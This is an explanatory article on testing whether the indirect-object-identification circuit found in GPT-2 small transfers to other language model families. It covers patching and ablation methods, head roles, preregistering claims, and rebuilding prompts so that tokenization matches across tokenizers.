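# Testing a Language Model Circuit in a Different Model Family

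## What a circuit claim says, and the methods used to test it

A circuit is a small set of components inside a neural network, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's answers from its internal parts. A circuit analysis usually starts in one language model, the source model. Only experiments can show whether the same account holds in another model, the target model. This is hardest to determine when the target comes from a different model family, a group of models that share a developer, architecture and training recipe, such as Pythia, Llama, Qwen or Gemma.

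*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The model is GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters and was released by OpenAI in 2019. The paper studies it on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, which appears once, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice.

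### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Together, these vectors are called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so a component in layer 9 can use what a component in layer 3 added. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

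Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head's QK matrix determines how much the head attends to the current position and each earlier one, using weights that add up to one. Its OV matrix determines what the head copies from those positions into the stream at the current position. For example, a head at "to" copies the name "Mary" to the output if it puts most of its weight on "Mary" and its OV matrix turns a name's vector into an increase in that name's logit.

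An attention head computes a query at the position it attends from and a key at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. The head then moves information, called the value, from each position in proportion to its weight. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing the later head's queries, keys or values, and this distinction matters when tracing connections between heads.

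Each layer also has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. The model can be represented as a graph in which each head and MLP block is a node, and an edge runs from one component to another that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and its place in the layer, counting from zero, so "9.9" is head 9 of layer 9.

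### Logit difference, patching and ablation

To test a circuit, a researcher needs a number for how well the model does the task. For IOI the usual choice is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive logit difference means that the model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". A component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, which is why *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) prefers this measure to the plain probability of the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the logit difference can detect components that make the right answer less likely.

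The researcher also needs a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed prompt with a different correct answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, change one name in the second clause. The running example becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the correct answer becomes "John". Nothing else in the prompt changes, so any difference inside the model comes from which name is repeated.

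Activation patching takes a component's activation (the vector it produces) from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on the other. It works in two directions:

- **Noising.** Run the original prompt, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with its value on the counterfactual. If the logit difference falls, the model needed that activation to prefer "Mary".
- **Denoising.** Run the counterfactual, but insert the value of head 9.9 from the original prompt. If the model swings back towards "Mary", that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

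Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that denoising and noising can give different results. Some behaviors in real models need two components to both work correctly. Restoring only one of them has no effect, so denoising misses it, while noising finds it. Other behaviors need only one of two components, so noising misses a component that denoising would find, because the other still works when one is broken.

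Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. A component that registers "a person's name should come next" behaves the same way on both sentences above, so patching misses it, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise making small changes when exploring and using a wide range of prompts when confirming a finished hypothesis.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and three methods are common. Zero ablation of head 9.9, for example, sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation sets the output to its average over many prompts. Resample ablation, which is the same operation as noising, sets the output to its value on another prompt, such as the counterfactual. The choice of method affects the result. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They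 used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that a head is writing a name but removes which name it is.

Path patching tests a single connection by changing only what one component receives from another, whereas ordinary patching replaces a head's output and so affects everything after it. Path patching can show, for instance, whether head 8.6 alters the query of head 9.9.

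### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small follows a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that is repeated, and output the one that remains. They started at the logits and worked backward step by step, using path patching to find which earlier heads mattered. This traced the algorithm to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which fall into seven roles.

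| Role | Heads | Acts at | Looks mainly at | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
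| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | Takes over when the name movers are gone |

Some of these labels fit better than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and the study calls them "fuzzy". Researchers knew induction heads for continuing repeated sequences (after seeing A followed by B, they predict B when A returns), but here their output serves as a pointer to the earlier "John".

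The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix and on to the logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers pass the same test with the sign reversed. It is unclear why a model would have heads that lower the right answer's logit, but Wang and colleagues guess that they hedge against confident mistakes.

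Wang and colleagues ran a noising experiment on the S-inhibition heads. They replaced the output of all four heads with their output on sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now gave "John" about as large an advantage as it had given "Mary". They then tested two signals in that output separately. Reversing only the information about where the first "John" stood lowered the logit difference to −0.99, while reversing only the information about which name it was lowered it to 1.77. The position signal therefore does more than the name signal to steer the name movers away from "John".

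When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their function. Anyone who relied on that ablation alone would wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

Over 100,000 examples, the intact model had a mean logit difference of 3.56. It preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time and gave the indirect object an average probability of 49%. Later runs on the same model scored lower. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, finds that GPT-2 small prefers the indirect object only 57% of the time and concludes that it cannot do the task. Xu's figure and the 99.3% measure the same preference in the same model. A baseline also depends on the prompts, so the gap probably comes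 from the prompts or from how the experiment fed them in.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance remains when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. The IOI circuit fell short of the full model by 0.46 when the other heads were mean-ablated, keeping 87% of the performance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller version with 13 heads, which left out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, came within 0.1 of the full model.

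Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. They did when the removed heads were a random set or all the heads with one role. But a search for the worst case found sets that produced gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. There is good evidence that these heads can do the task, but much weaker evidence that the model uses nothing else.

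The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed intact throughout these tests. Removing any single MLP block after the first layer had little effect, but removing all of these together brought the logit difference to −1.1.

### Why head numbers do not carry over

"Head 9.9 copies the name" is a precise statement about GPT-2 small. In another model, the head at that position has no particular connection to GPT-2 small's head 9.9, and it may not exist. Pythia 1B, for example, has eight heads per layer, so its layer 9 has no head 9.

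Even if the other model has a head with the same number, a head's number within its layer is only a label. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so their order does not affect the result. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that if the heads are shuffled and the output matrix is rearranged to match, the layer computes exactly what it did before. Training is therefore no more likely to put name-moving in slot 9 than in slot 2. The order of layers does matter, because they run in sequence, but the same layer number can mean a different relative depth. Layer 9 is near the end of a 12-layer model and in the first third of a 32-layer one.

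The same study measured the mismatch in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models were asked to describe a restaurant, and both wrongly wrote that it opened every day through "Sunday". For that token, Bar-Shalom and colleagues computed how much each head attended to the prompt rather than to the answer so far, then compared heads with the same layer and head number. The correlation across the 1,024 pairs was 0.04. Over 104 such tokens, it averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

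This result covers one attention measure on one kind of error, so it does not show that the two models have different kinds of head. Another result in the study indicates that useful attention patterns recur across models, though in heads at different positions. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained detectors of false statements on the attention patterns of several models and tested them on a model left out of the training. A detector built to ignore head order scored 67.8, and one that relied on head order scored 58.7, where 50 is chance.

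Induction heads, the role that researchers have looked for most widely, also have different numbers in different models. In GPT-2 small, the clearest ones in the IOI circuit are 5.5 and 6.9. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) locates induction heads at 4.4, 7.0 and 7.1 in Pythia 1B, and at 2.11, 4.12 and 12.8 in OLMo 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The numbers also differ within a family. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists the top five induction heads for Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, and the two lists have no number in common.

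A head may not keep the same position from one model to another, even when the architecture and training data are the same. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting weights and had to match heads across runs by their attention patterns. In an eight-layer model, the best matches were almost perfect in the first layer, but similarity fell to about 0.70 in the middle layers. Most matches were at a similar depth, so relative depth is a reasonable hint about where to look, at least between models of the same design.

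Heads can even change function within one model. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia-160M through training and saw head 4.6 become a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of text, then abruptly stop acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its function, and the model still solved IOI by the same steps.

A claim that can apply to another model therefore has to leave out layer and head numbers. It can describe a role, such as a late head that looks from the last position to the indirect object and raises that name's logit. It can describe a connection, such as S-inhibition heads changing where the name movers look by altering their queries. Or it can describe the algorithm, which is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. A claim about the algorithm can hold in a model where a claim about a role fails. Tigges and colleagues found, for example, that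 Pythia-160M follows much the same algorithm as GPT-2 small without using duplicate-token heads.

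## Stating the claim and choosing the target model

To test a finding in a second model, a researcher has to turn it into a prediction about that model that could be wrong. For example, a researcher who knows that GPT-2 small has name-mover heads could predict that Pythia 1B has them too, which is testable because a search for them could find none.

The prediction should also go no further than the original evidence supports. Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out criteria for judging circuit claims, describes a common mismatch between evidence and claim, in which an ablation shows that a model depends on head 9.9 for IOI and the researcher concludes that the head implements a name-moving algorithm. The ablation supports only the dependence. To support the algorithm, the researcher would have to swap the relevant part of the activation between prompts and show that the answer changes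 as the algorithm implies.

### Five strengths of claim

The weakest circuit claim is that two models share a behaviour, and the strongest is that they share features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few such directions. The table lists five versions of the IOI claim, which differ in strength.

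| What is the same | Prediction for the target model | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on nearly all IOI prompts | The average logit difference is near zero or negative |
| Algorithm | It finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other | Repeating "Mary" as well does not lower the logit difference |
| Head roles | Some late heads look from "to" to "Mary" and directly raise its logit; others look from "to" to the second "John" and steer attention away from that name | No head has both the attention pattern and the effect |
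| Connections between roles | S-inhibition heads change where the name movers look by altering their queries | Patching only that path leaves the name movers' attention unchanged |
| Features | The S-inhibition heads carry one signal for where the first "John" stood and another for which name it was | Reversing either signal leaves the logit difference unchanged |

These claims do not form a strict sequence. All of them depend on the behaviour, and a claim about connections also depends on the roles they connect. But an algorithm can carry over without all the original roles, as it did in Pythia-160M, and a feature could carry over even if different heads write it. Bali and colleagues give some reason to expect this, as they found that the residual stream was more stable across retrained copies of a model than the heads that write to it.

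Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm in the table on GPT-2 small. If the model discards repeated names, a prompt that repeats both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John gives something away, so that each name appeared twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. Passing this test is weak evidence for the algorithm, because a model that picks whichever name appears less often in the prompt would also pass, though failing it would be strong evidence against the algorithm.

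Wang and colleagues also traced the position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. They replaced the output of these heads with output from sentences in which the first "John" stood elsewhere. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as making the same change to the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. A researcher can therefore predict more specifically that the target model's duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position of the repeated name but hardly any information about which name it is.

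Every test is worth running on the source model first. For example, ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small does not destroy performance, because its backup heads take over. A target model that also kept performing well after this ablation would be behaving like the source.

### Trott's axes of correspondence

Two circuits can also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with what they compute. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

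- **Functional.** The components do the same job. Both models have heads that copy the indirect object to the output, for example.
- **Developmental.** They appear at a similar point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens of text.
- **Positional.** They sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth. GPT-2 small's name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of 12. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists those of Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers, as 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7.
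- **Relational.** They interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head relies on a previous-token head.
- **Configurational.** They occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights or activations.

Induction heads generalize well on most of these axes. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and their interaction with previous-token heads is part of their definition. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott knew of no study that had compared them on the configurational axis.

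Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on one-back heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. (The previous-token heads in the IOI circuit are of this kind.) The sample was four sizes of Pythia, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions trained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Trott took 16 checkpoints, or saved copies from different points in training, and ran sentences from ten English stories through each one. A head's score was its average attention to the previous token:

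one-back score = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, j) is the head's attention from token i to token j. A head that always put all its attention on the previous token would score 1.

Strong one-back attention emerged at about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. Trott took the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint and compared the resulting curves across models. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed one-back attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

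The location of the strongest heads varied more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they tended to be in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, they tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

Timing may have generalised better than location because looking one token back helps any model to predict text, so models learn to do it early in training. Which layer does it may not matter much, since every later layer can read the result from the residual stream. Trott suggests that there may be several stable places for this kind of attention head to form, but does not test this.

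The way the study measured timing also made agreement more likely. The curves track the best head anywhere in the model, so differences in location cannot affect them. They all stay flat and then rise, which raises their correlations. The location results are also less secure because they changed when Trott used a different measure of one-back attention, while the timing results did not. All the models came from one family and learned from the same data, so the agreement in timing may not extend to a model trained on different data.

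Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for heads that help to settle a word's meaning, for example by attending from "lamb" back to "marinated" or "friendly". Across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the helpful word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. This evidence is only partly independent because the helpful word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous word would also score well.

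Trott treats shared function as the minimum standard for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strictly necessary one. Even if function alone settles the question, the other axes, such as where and when the circuits arose, still seem informative, especially since functional tests are imperfect. If two circuits do the same job but emerge at different times, the difference may be traceable to the models' size or data. Agreement on several axes also makes it more credible that the match is real. Functional tests are still needed, though, and Trott's own study lacked them. It measured only the heads' attention patterns and never tested whether the models' predictions depend on those heads.

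### From another seed to another family

The choice of target model determines what we can conclude from a result. It helps to order the options by how much each one changes about the model.

The closest target is another seed of the same model, with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. If the circuit is missing there, it may be an accident of one training run, and there is little point in looking for it in other families. Finding it rules out that accident but little else. Few developers release several seeds of a model, which is one reason so many of these studies use Pythia. The alternative is to train new copies, as Bali and colleagues did for 26 small designs. They trained 50 copies of most designs and five of each 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small. They did not look for the IOI circuit, so their results show how much heads vary but not whether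 this circuit appears again after retraining.

The next step is to test another size in the same family, which keeps the recipe but changes the number of layers and heads. If the circuit also appears there, it does not depend on one scale. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found a partial match. A small set of heads again acted directly on the logits, but some of them did not attend to either name, so they do not fit the name-mover role.

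A size comparison is impossible if one of the models cannot do the task. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, an early attempt to apply circuit methods to a large model. They studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the correct option. Chinchilla scored 68%, but the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the level of guessing, so they had no working circuit to compare.

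The methods did carry over to Chinchilla. The model has 80 layers of 64 heads, yet Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter. Patching those 45 components together recovered most of the performance. Some were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the label of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads track an item's place in a list, but this explained only part of the heads' behaviour when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. A description of a head's role can thus fail on new prompts in the same model, so researchers should state which prompts a claim covers. The study tested the methods, although Xu cites it as a test of whether circuits from small models port to Chinchilla.

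The most distant target is a model from another family. A pass there is the most impressive because a shared recipe cannot explain it, but a failure is the hardest to interpret because architecture, data and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) usually all change at once. Xu tested IOI in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. All three preferred the indirect object on at least 99.6% of prompts, so the behaviour carried over, but the most important role differed. The largest drop in accuracy came from ablating previous-token heads in Pythia 1B (82 percentage points), S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B (32 points) and name movers in OLMoE (18 points). However, ablating the S-inhibition heads also lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 33 points, about as much as in OLMo 1B, so a difference in which role matters most does not mean that the models share no roles.

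Simpler mechanisms may be more likely to recur across model families. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that the same three models each rely on three or four induction heads to continue repeated random sequences. This evidence is limited because accuracy before ablation was only about 4% in Pythia 1B and 1% in OLMo 1B.

Going from GPT-2 small to a large Qwen model changes both size and family. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) separates the two by testing IOI in three sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion. If the families differ at every size, size alone is unlikely to be the cause. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6*, researchers should report tests across sizes separately from tests across families, because success in a larger model of the same family is evidence of robustness, not of generality across architectures.

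### What to record about the target

Before running any experiments, the researcher should write down how the target differs from the source, starting with training data and tokenizer. Xu's OLMo 1B and OLMoE have closely related training data and a similar basic architecture, so comparing them reveals more about their main difference than comparing either with Pythia would.

The main difference is that OLMo 1B is dense, meaning it uses all its weights on every token, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of OLMoE's MLP layers contains 64 separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them. A claim that treats "the MLP block in layer 5" as one component needs restating for a mixture-of-experts model.

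The attention variant affects what counts as a head. In GPT-2 small, every head has its own query, key and value. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 14 query heads share two sets of keys and values, so changing one key affects several heads. A claim about a single head's keys therefore has no exact equivalent in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

It also matters whether the target is a base model, trained only to continue text, or an instruction-tuned one, trained further to answer requests. IOI prompts are unfinished sentences, which suit a base model. An instruction-tuned model may respond to the sentence instead of finishing it, so a difference could come from the extra training rather than the model family. The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, is worth recording if the developer has published it. Bali and colleagues found that heads in deeper models were more consistent across seeds when trained with AdamW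 than with Adam, although the models predicted text about equally well.

Finally, the researcher should record the software's version and check that it can read and replace the activations the claim mentions, because documented features do not always work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a published circuit-discovery library on GPT-2 small, and one of the library's seven documented objectives crashed in all 220 attempts on IOI, the library's standard task.

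### Fixing the definitions first

The same study shows how much the answer can depend on the researcher's choices. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, varying choices such as the ablation method, the performance measure and the size cut-off. Every option came from published code. About half the combinations yielded a circuit, and Mahale described each circuit in a short statement giving its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

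Some of that disagreement is only about size. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, the figure fell to 27%. But this is for one model on one task, before any change of family. Someone who picked the settings after seeing the target's results could probably make the circuit seem either to transfer or to fail.

Researchers should set the prompts, the measure, the ablation method, the definition of each role and the passing threshold before examining the target model. In all three models, for example, Xu counts a head as an S-inhibition candidate only if it gives one of the subject's positions at least 0.1 of its attention and at least twice what it gives the indirect object. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting numerical thresholds in advance stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

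It is easy to relax such a threshold. For a group of heads to count as a secondary cause, Xu requires that ablating it do at least three times as much damage as ablating random heads from the same layers. Ablating the name movers in OLMo 1B did 1.8 times as much damage, but Xu still lists them as a partial secondary cause.

Researchers can still add new ideas after fixing the plan. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the non-transformer model Mamba-2, registered its main predictions before running its experiments. The researchers later filed a timestamped amendment to add a comparison with Pythia before running it, and they labelled the controls devised during revision as post hoc. Readers can therefore tell predictions from explanations found afterwards.

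## Rebuilding the prompts for a new tokenizer

Two model families rarely share a tokenizer. A name that is one token in GPT-2 small may be two in the target model, which shifts every later word by one position and leaves no single logit for the name. An experiment that reuses the old prompts can then patch the wrong word or score the wrong answer without raising an error. The researcher therefore has to rebuild the prompts so that they split into tokens the same way in every model under test.

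### Choosing words that stay whole

The first step is to run a list of candidate names, places and objects through every tokenizer and keep only the words that are a single token in all of them. Wang and colleagues only had to do this for GPT-2 small. They used 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects, all one token long, so that token positions would match across sentences from the same template when they averaged activations.

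Xu applied the rule to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE together, which left 42 names, six places and six objects. Xu used these to build 500 IOI prompts on a single template with the wording of the running example. Half put the indirect object first ("Mary and John ... John gave") and half put the subject first ("John and Mary ... John gave"). Without this balance, a head that always attended to the first name in the sentence would be hard to tell from a name mover.

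The rule also cut down a second task. In the greater-than task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits higher than 32. This works only if the tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32". All three tokenizers merge the digits of years that begin with 19, probably because such years are so common in their training text, so Xu left them out. The finding therefore covers only earlier years. (The paper counts six centuries, but the range it gives, 14 to 18, contains five, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the list in the code.)

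Using a shared word list reduces variety, and results can depend on which names are used. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes running GPT-2 small on all of the roughly 9 million prompts that the original names, places and objects can form in the templates that put the subject first. With Lisa as the subject and Katie as the indirect object, the average logit difference was 0.02, compared with about 1.8 when Lisa appeared with other names. A list of 42 names could by chance contain more or fewer such pairs than the original 100, so the source model should run on the shortened list too.

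*Architecture, Not Scale* sampled 500 IOI sentences for each model and filtered for names that were one token long. Filtering separately for each tokenizer may give the models different names, and an effect of the names could then look like a difference between the models.

### Leading spaces and start tokens

In the tokenizers discussed here, a space is usually attached to the word after it. "Mary" at the start of a text and " Mary" in the middle of a sentence are therefore tokenized differently, and one may be a single token while the other is split into several. Names should be tokenized with the space attached. Xu also tested sequences such as days of the week, and put a space at the start of each prompt so that the first item had a leading space like the rest.

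For the same reason, an IOI prompt should end at "to", with no space after it, and the answers to score are " Mary" and " John". A trailing space often becomes a token of its own. The model then has to continue a sequence that was rare in its training data, and the score for " Mary" is for a name after two spaces. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) scored " Yes" and " No" with the leading space because their prompts, which had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", did not end in a separate whitespace token.

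Some tokenizers also put a special start token before every text, and some interpretability libraries add one whether or not the tokenizer does. A start token shifts every other token's position by one, and it can change what the heads do, because many heads attend mostly to the first position. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* classifies 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 78% of those in OLMo 1B as attending mainly to the first position.

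If there is no start token, these heads attend to a real word. This can matter a great deal if the word is a name, though it hardly matters if the word is "When". One of Xu's other tasks uses prompts like "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in London. Mary lives in", and Xu gives their length as 13 tokens. The words and full stops account for all 13, so there was no start token and the first name was in the position these heads attend to by default. The safest choice is to follow the developer's training convention, if it is documented, in every run.

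### Labelling positions by role

Bhardia and colleagues patched the number prompts position by position to find where changing the input changed the answer. In every model, patching the start of either number affected the answer. The two numbers started at positions 3 and 9 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, but at positions 3 and 7 in Llama 3 8B.

Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 give each digit its own token, while Llama 3 groups up to three digits, so "1923" becomes "192" and "3". A script that patched position 9 in all three models would patch the activations at the first digit of the second number in Qwen and Gemma, but at the question mark in Llama.

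Even at the right position, the interventions differ between models. Patching the first token of the second number replaces one digit in Qwen but three in Llama, so the effect in Llama cannot be attributed to the first digit alone. Position numbers are also easy to get wrong. For eight-digit numbers in Qwen2.5-3B, the paper places the second number at position 11, but with one token per digit it should start at 13.

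It is better to store the roles with each prompt and let the tokenizer work out the positions. Wang and colleagues label the indirect object IO, the two mentions of the subject S1 and S2, and the last token END. They also need S1+1, the token just after the first mention, because the previous-token heads write there. In GPT-2 small without a start token, counting from zero, the running example gives:

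| Role | Indirect object first | Subject first |
|---|---|---|
| IO | 1 ("Mary") | 3 ("Mary") |
| S1 | 3 ("John") | 1 ("John") |
| S1+1 | 4 ("went") | 2 ("and") |
| S2 | 9 ("John") | 9 ("John") |
| END | 13 ("to") | 13 ("to") |

Three of the five positions change with the order of the names, so even an experiment on one model needs the labels. Without them, an average over "position 3" would mix subjects with indirect objects.

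Roles can also cover phrases of different lengths. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) divides each prompt into labelled spans, using what it calls a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject span. In another prompt, "Black Plague" fills the same span, and the analysis treats the two words as one position. (Training a crosscoder, a dictionary of features for two models at once, needs a similar alignment for ordinary running text, where the researcher cannot choose the words.)

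### Keeping counterfactuals the same length

Activation patching usually copies a vector from one position in one run to the same position in another. If the counterfactual prompt is one token longer, every position after the extra token holds a different word. Bhardia and colleagues avoided this by swapping the two numbers, which normally leaves the length unchanged. In IOI, any one-token name can replace any other without changing the length.

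The distance between the two mentions of the subject matters too. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads with output from prompts that had extra text at the beginning but kept this distance the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The position signal in GPT-2 small seems to depend on how far back the first mention is, not on its absolute position. Adding a start token doesn't change that distance, but using a place name that takes two tokens does.

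Wang and colleagues used several variants of the IOI prompt, each of which removes or reverses different information:

| Change to the running example | Result | Effect on the information |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the repeated name | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Reverses both which name repeats and where it first stood |
| Swap the first two names | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Reverses only where the repeated name first stood |
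| Use new names in the same pattern | "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to" | Keeps the position, replaces the names |
| Use three different names | "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" | Removes the repetition |

The choice of variant can change how important a component appears. Patching in the S-inhibition heads' output from the first variant reversed GPT-2 small's preference. Patching in their output from prompts with new names in the same pattern only reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, because the position signal was intact. Using the first variant on the source model and the third on the target would make the target's heads look much weaker, even if they had the same function.

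For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged activations only over sentences from the same template, since a given position might hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. A target model with a different tokenizer needs its own averages, computed on the rebuilt prompts.

### When the answer takes more than one token

A one-token rule favours common English names. The shared vocabulary may contain too few names from other languages to build a test, and some tasks have no one-word answers. A study can proceed in three ways, and may need more than one.

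**Score the whole answer.** The researcher adds up the log-probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

log P(answer) = log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + ...

The score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one then replaces the logit difference. For one-token names, the two measures are identical. This method needs an extra run for each answer and is biased against names with more tokens, so both names in a pair should have the same number of tokens. The terms for later tokens may also measure spelling more than the choice of name, because a model given the first half of a rare name can often predict the rest. Comparing only the first tokens takes less compute, but it fails if both names start with the same token, and the first token may also begin unrelated words.

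A researcher can patch the whole name by replacing the activations at every one of its tokens, which leaves no part of the original name at those positions. But the experiment then can't show which token carried the information. The replacement name also needs to have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the researcher has to average or drop some vectors, which may produce activations the model would never compute itself.

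One option is to patch only the last token of the name. These models read from left to right, so the last token is the first position at which the whole name is available. Patching it is simple and works for names of different lengths, provided the rest of the prompt is aligned by role. But later heads can still read the earlier tokens directly. This is a risk in IOI, where the model has to output the first token of the name and a name mover may well copy it from the name's first token in the prompt. If patching the last token has no effect, the researcher should try the whole span before concluding that the name does not matter there.

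### Prompts for instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model is trained on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. A chat template is the code that adds these markers to a message. If a researcher puts an IOI sentence in the user's turn, the prompt ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, so "to" is no longer in the last position.

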